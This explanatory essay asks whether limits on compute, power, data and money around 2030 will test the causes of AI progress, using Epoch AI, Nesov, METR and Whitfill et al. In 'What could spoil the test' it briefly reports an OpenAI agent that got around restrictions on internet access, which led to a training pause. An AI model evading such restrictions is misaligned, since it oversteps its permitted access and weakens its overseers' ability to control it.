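| Reliable AI for everyday errands | Likely to take much longer than ten years | Plausible by 2030, probable by 2035 | No agreed measure | About 2030 |
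| Large firms reporting any effect of AI on profit | A slow rise | A rapid rise once AI can adapt itself to jobs | 37% | 2028 |
| AI progress if growth in compute slows | Slows too | Continues, because AI does the research | Compute still growing quickly | About 2030 |
| Long-term real interest rates | Stay in their usual range | Rise well above it before growth does | About 2.5% in 2025 | Any time |
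| Capital's share of American business income | Changes slowly | Rises towards 80% or more | About 46% in 2025 | Early 2030s |
| Growth of world output | Stays near 3% a year | Passes 10%, on the way to 30% in the explosive version | About 3% | 2030s |

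## Will limits on compute, power, data and money around 2030 provide a test?

AI companies have been increasing training compute about fourfold a year, and they probably cannot do so for much longer. When that growth slows, the causes of AI progress should become clearer. Progress will slow too if better models depend mainly on more chips, but it could continue at close to its old pace if AI is doing much of the research that improves AI.

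### Why compute cannot keep growing this fast

Better chips account for only part of the growth. Epoch AI found in 2024 that spending on training runs was rising about 2.5-fold a year. AI companies could also take a larger share of the world's chip production. In 2024, production of Nvidia's leading AI chip, the H100, used only about 5% of the capacity of one advanced process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes it. TSMC can make more AI chips by making fewer chips for phones, but only until AI chips take up most of its capacity.

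Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI hardware, estimated in 2025 when AI training systems would become too expensive to fund. He calculated that the systems used to train leading models were becoming about 3.5 times as powerful and 2.35 times as expensive each year. At that rate, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought $140 billion was borderline plausible, but $770 billion was probably impossible unless AI had become much more capable by then.

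Once spending levels off, training compute can grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. On Nesov's figures, the industry would increase training compute 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and then need until about 2050 to do it again. After a reader argued that chip production would keep growing and Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, Nesov moved the 2050 date to about 2045. Another reader pointed out that chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so flat spending could also slow how fast chips improve.

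Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument, which he called "this decade or bust", in a 2024 addendum to Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He expected compute and better algorithms together to bring about five tenfold gains in four years, whereas Moore's law at its best brought one to one and a half per decade. He thought three sources of growth would weaken by the early 2030s, because companies could not spend much more than $1 trillion on a cluster, chips would already be fully specialised for AI, and most people with the talent to improve algorithms would already be working on them.

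Aschenbrenner used to think that expecting AGI this decade was the classic fallacy of believing one's own time to be special. He changed his mind because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, and effective compute is growing unusually fast. Suppose AGI needs between 1 and 20 more tenfold increases, with each number equally likely. If the industry achieves five in the next four years and then one every four years, the chance of AGI arriving is 25% in the first four years and 5% in each four-year period after that.

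This is a better reason to expect AGI soon than excitement about a new technology. It also commits Aschenbrenner to the prediction that AGI might be a long way off if it has not arrived by the early 2030s.

### Epoch's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 could use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used. That is enough to continue the fourfold annual growth in training compute to the end of the decade. The table gives the range that Epoch thought each limit would allow.

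| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch expected power to be the first limit to matter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,000 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts. A 2030 run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long, so the 2030 run would need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch estimated that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts available for AI by then, and that the best-supplied company could use about 8 gigawatts of it for one run.

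The same run would need almost 20 million chips as powerful as an H100. Epoch estimated that the world would have to produce around 100 million, since no company is likely to get more than about a fifth of the supply. The main obstacles were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. One analyst firm expected production of high-bandwidth memory to grow by 45% a year until 2028.

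Data was the most uncertain limit. Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), while the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. Images and video might triple the total. Models can also generate their own training data. Epoch left such data out of its estimate, but guessed that relying on it would roughly double the compute needed to train a model.

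Nesov thinks text will run out sooner, because many new models use only a small part of their network for each token. This saves compute, but these models need more text to make the best use of the compute they have. He estimates that such a model might need 1,400 trillion tokens in 2028, nearly three times what Epoch found on the web. Developers can reuse text several times with little loss, but fourteen passes through 100 trillion good tokens would probably work much worse than new text.

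Latency is a more distant limit. Each batch of training data has to pass through a model's layers in order, and the next batch can't start until the result is ready. Larger models have more layers, so at some point even unlimited chips could not finish the training in time.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

Data centres have grown about as fast as Epoch AI expected. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW in November. This counts only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20–40%. Epoch had expected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so this one reached the bottom of that range about four years early.

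The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026 the largest site had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, and Meta planned one with 3.7 million for January 2028. Meta's plan implies a doubling roughly every eight months, so there is little sign of a slowdown before 2028. If growth continued at that rate, one site could hold the equivalent of the 20 million H100s needed for Epoch's 2030 training run by late 2029.

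The plans for later in 2028 look weaker. Nesov's trend implied about 5 GW that year, but he doubted that anyone would build a site that large so soon and thought 2 GW more likely. The largest site Epoch AI tracks for 2028, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 GW of computing hardware, or around 3 GW with overheads. This could be an early sign of slower growth, but companies can train one model across several sites, and Epoch lists only sites where construction has begun. Its power estimates can also easily be 40% too high or too low.

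Chip production is on or ahead of schedule. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. That total has to grow by only 38% a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2030. So shortages of memory and packaging had not stopped the expansion by 2025, though either still could as orders grow.

Money may run out before chips do. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. BloombergNEF reports that analysts significantly raised their estimates of large data-centre companies' spending between August 2025 and February 2026. Four more years of 77% growth would take the four companies' investment to about $7 trillion in 2030. Sam Altman tried to raise that much for AI infrastructure in early 2024, and investors and chipmakers did not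 take it seriously. It is also more than a tenth of what workers worldwide earn, which Epoch AI puts at about $60 trillion a year. Companies might spend that much if AI could do a large part of the world's work, but they are unlikely to otherwise.

The electricity grid is harder to expand than the data centres. Companies can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but Epoch AI found that new transmission lines take about ten, and that new American power plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Planned projects could add more than 20 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide, but Quartz (2026) questions whether there will be enough wires, transformers and power plants to supply them. Virginia now makes the largest new customers pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they reserve, even if they use less. That should discourage speculative projects, so some of the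 planned capacity may never be built.

### Longer waits for each expansion

Growth could slow before companies reach any of these limits, because larger projects take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and releasing it.

| What the company has to do | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
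| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Six months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times matter because investors do not know whether a much larger model will pay for itself. They are likely to fund one expansion and see how much the resulting products earn before funding the next. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch thought longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

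Training runs can keep growing quickly for a little longer than the total stock of chips can. Epoch thought companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. But this would leave fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers, and that share cannot rise above 100%.

Builders have already beaten some of these lead times. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. In 2025 Epoch said Meta's Hyperion site would open in late 2029 or 2030, but by November 2026 it expected Meta to finish it in 2028. Epoch was also unsure of the size of the effect. Its article gives a year per tenfold increase in one place and eight months in another, and says four months would be plausible. The delay to 2035 is therefore a rough guess, though it is hard to see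 how anyone could build chip factories as quickly as xAI built a data centre.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. They began by assuming that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

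Y = F(A × C)

If a 1% increase in A × C lengthens the horizon by ε%, then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

They then used Charles Jones's model of research, but with experimental compute E in place of researchers:

yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, A settles into growth at a constant rate, which requires the top and bottom of that fraction to grow equally fast. So

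growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If companies always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total. Putting the two results together gives

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at fairly steady rates up to 2025, which implies that ε was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon.

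Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon should double about every seven months, which matches METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time should be about 14 months if compute only doubles every year, and about 28 months at Nesov's 1.4-fold annual growth.

The equation for A does not include researchers, so in this model a million automated researchers would achieve nothing without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only explosion. Their forecast therefore describes what should happen if AI does not sustain its own progress. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that staff would keep growing by 60%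 a year, and did not consider AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections for future compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI that can do one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks AI can do with 80% reliability are shorter, so more of the progress needed to reach one-month tasks happens after growth has slowed.

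To check that ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their performance should come mostly from compute. A single value of ε fitted both families well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but the gains seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. Two families are too few to establish whether this shrinkage is real. If it is, the delays will be longer. Allowing for it raised the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

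### Where the trends stand

Time horizons have recently grown faster than this model would predict. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project are closer to four months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equation, horizons would have sped up this much only if compute had also grown much faster, but training compute was already growing four- or fivefold a year before 2024.

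AI may already have been speeding up research, but the growth of reinforcement learning is a less dramatic explanation. Around 2024, developers began using this method to train models to reason at length through trial and error. It used very little compute at first, so companies could increase that amount much faster than total training compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, this source of growth will also run out. A slowdown in 2027 might therefore result from the end of this catch-up rather than a shortage of chips.

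METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month, about 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI will reach it in about 14 months, by May 2027. If doubling takes eight months, AI will reach it in 27 months, in mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than the 2029 date implied by the old trend, so a slowdown after 2028 may come too late to delay this milestone.

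Tasks that AI can do with 80% reliability would make a better test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives figures from METR's data file, lists an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Reaching a horizon of a working month would take about seven more doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen in July 2028, and at eight months, in late 2030, so the slowdown could make a visible difference.

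The measurements may not be good enough to detect it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. Even below that, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a range of 3.5 doublings, or about 14 months of progress at the recent pace. To measure longer horizons, METR would need tasks that take skilled people weeks or months. One person would need more than eight years just to complete a hundred one-month tasks and record how long each takes.

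Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It has risen by roughly 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. But Epoch will have to keep adding harder tasks as models saturate the old ones. If the new tasks are of a different kind, they could change the trend even if the models' rate of progress stayed the same.

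### What each outcome would show

Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues give a rough idea of how large a change to look for. By their figures, quadrupling training compute each year adds about 9 points to a model's score on the index, and tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7. The total of 16 points a year is close to the actual rate. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, it would add about 2 points, and any further gain would depend on algorithms.

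| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency once compute slows | Points gained on the index per year |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (it slows in proportion to compute) | About 4 |
| 3-fold (it continues as before) | About 9 |
| 8.6-fold (it makes up for the missing compute) | About 16 |

A fall to about 4 points a year would mean that algorithmic progress had depended on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. It would support the critics' claim that the forecasters mistook the steep part of an S-curve for an endless trend. AI could still have large effects, because the models of 2030 might already be good enough to change most office work, and firms would be adopting them for years.

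Continued progress of 16 points a year or more would be strong evidence for the transformative-AI view. Companies would be improving their algorithms more than eightfold every year, which human researchers have never clearly managed, and automated research would be the obvious explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that hospitals and courts would change slowly.

A result of about 9 points would be harder to interpret. People and AI would be improving algorithms as quickly as before while compute grew much more slowly, which would be evidence against a strict compute bottleneck. But companies might have achieved that by hiring more researchers, or by choosing experiments that needed fewer chips. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many people and how much compute each company used for research, and most companies keep those figures secret.

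The result will also take time to appear. A model released in 2030 will depend on chips ordered years before and on experiments from 2028 and 2029. One disappointing year would therefore be weak evidence, much weaker than two or three years of slower compute growth.

### What could spoil the test

Companies might deliberately slow down before they run short of compute, power, data or money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the end of the month, as it described in *Path to Astra*. In September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, it paused all training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also paused some of its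 riskier training for several weeks.

A two-week pause hardly affects the trend. At 16 points a year, it amounts to about 0.6 points on the index, less than the difference between many successive models. Longer pauses, or the slower pace that Amodei has called for, could look like a shortage of compute to anyone who sees only released models. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters, so released models can now lag behind what companies have built. Graders would have to compare progress with the compute that companies used, and include models they had finished but not released.

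Regulation could have the same effect, depending on what it restricted. Limits on new power plants or data centres would slow the growth of compute but leave researchers free to improve algorithms, which would come close to providing the test. Rules that limited training or automated research would slow everything at once, so the result would be weak evidence of what AI could have done.

A financial bust would be the hardest case to interpret. Nesov compares the present with the dot-com boom, when the largest projects cost about $19–26 billion in today's money and the companies behind them later collapsed. He expects something similar in the early 2030s if AI does not improve enough to justify the spending. Investors would then cut funding for research staff as well as chips, so progress might slow even if AI was making researchers much more productive. The bust would still count against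 forecasts of rapid economic transformation, because it would mean customers were not paying enough for AI to cover its costs.

Revenue could instead rise fast enough to remove the limit. The leading AI companies' sales have been growing several-fold a year, and Nesov's ceiling assumes that AI will earn roughly what today's large technology companies do. AI that could do a substantial part of the world's paid work would be worth far more, and investors might then pay for trillion-dollar clusters. Compute would then keep growing past 2030, so there would be no test of whether AI can progress without that growth. But sales on that scale would be better evidence of a transformed economy than any benchmark score.
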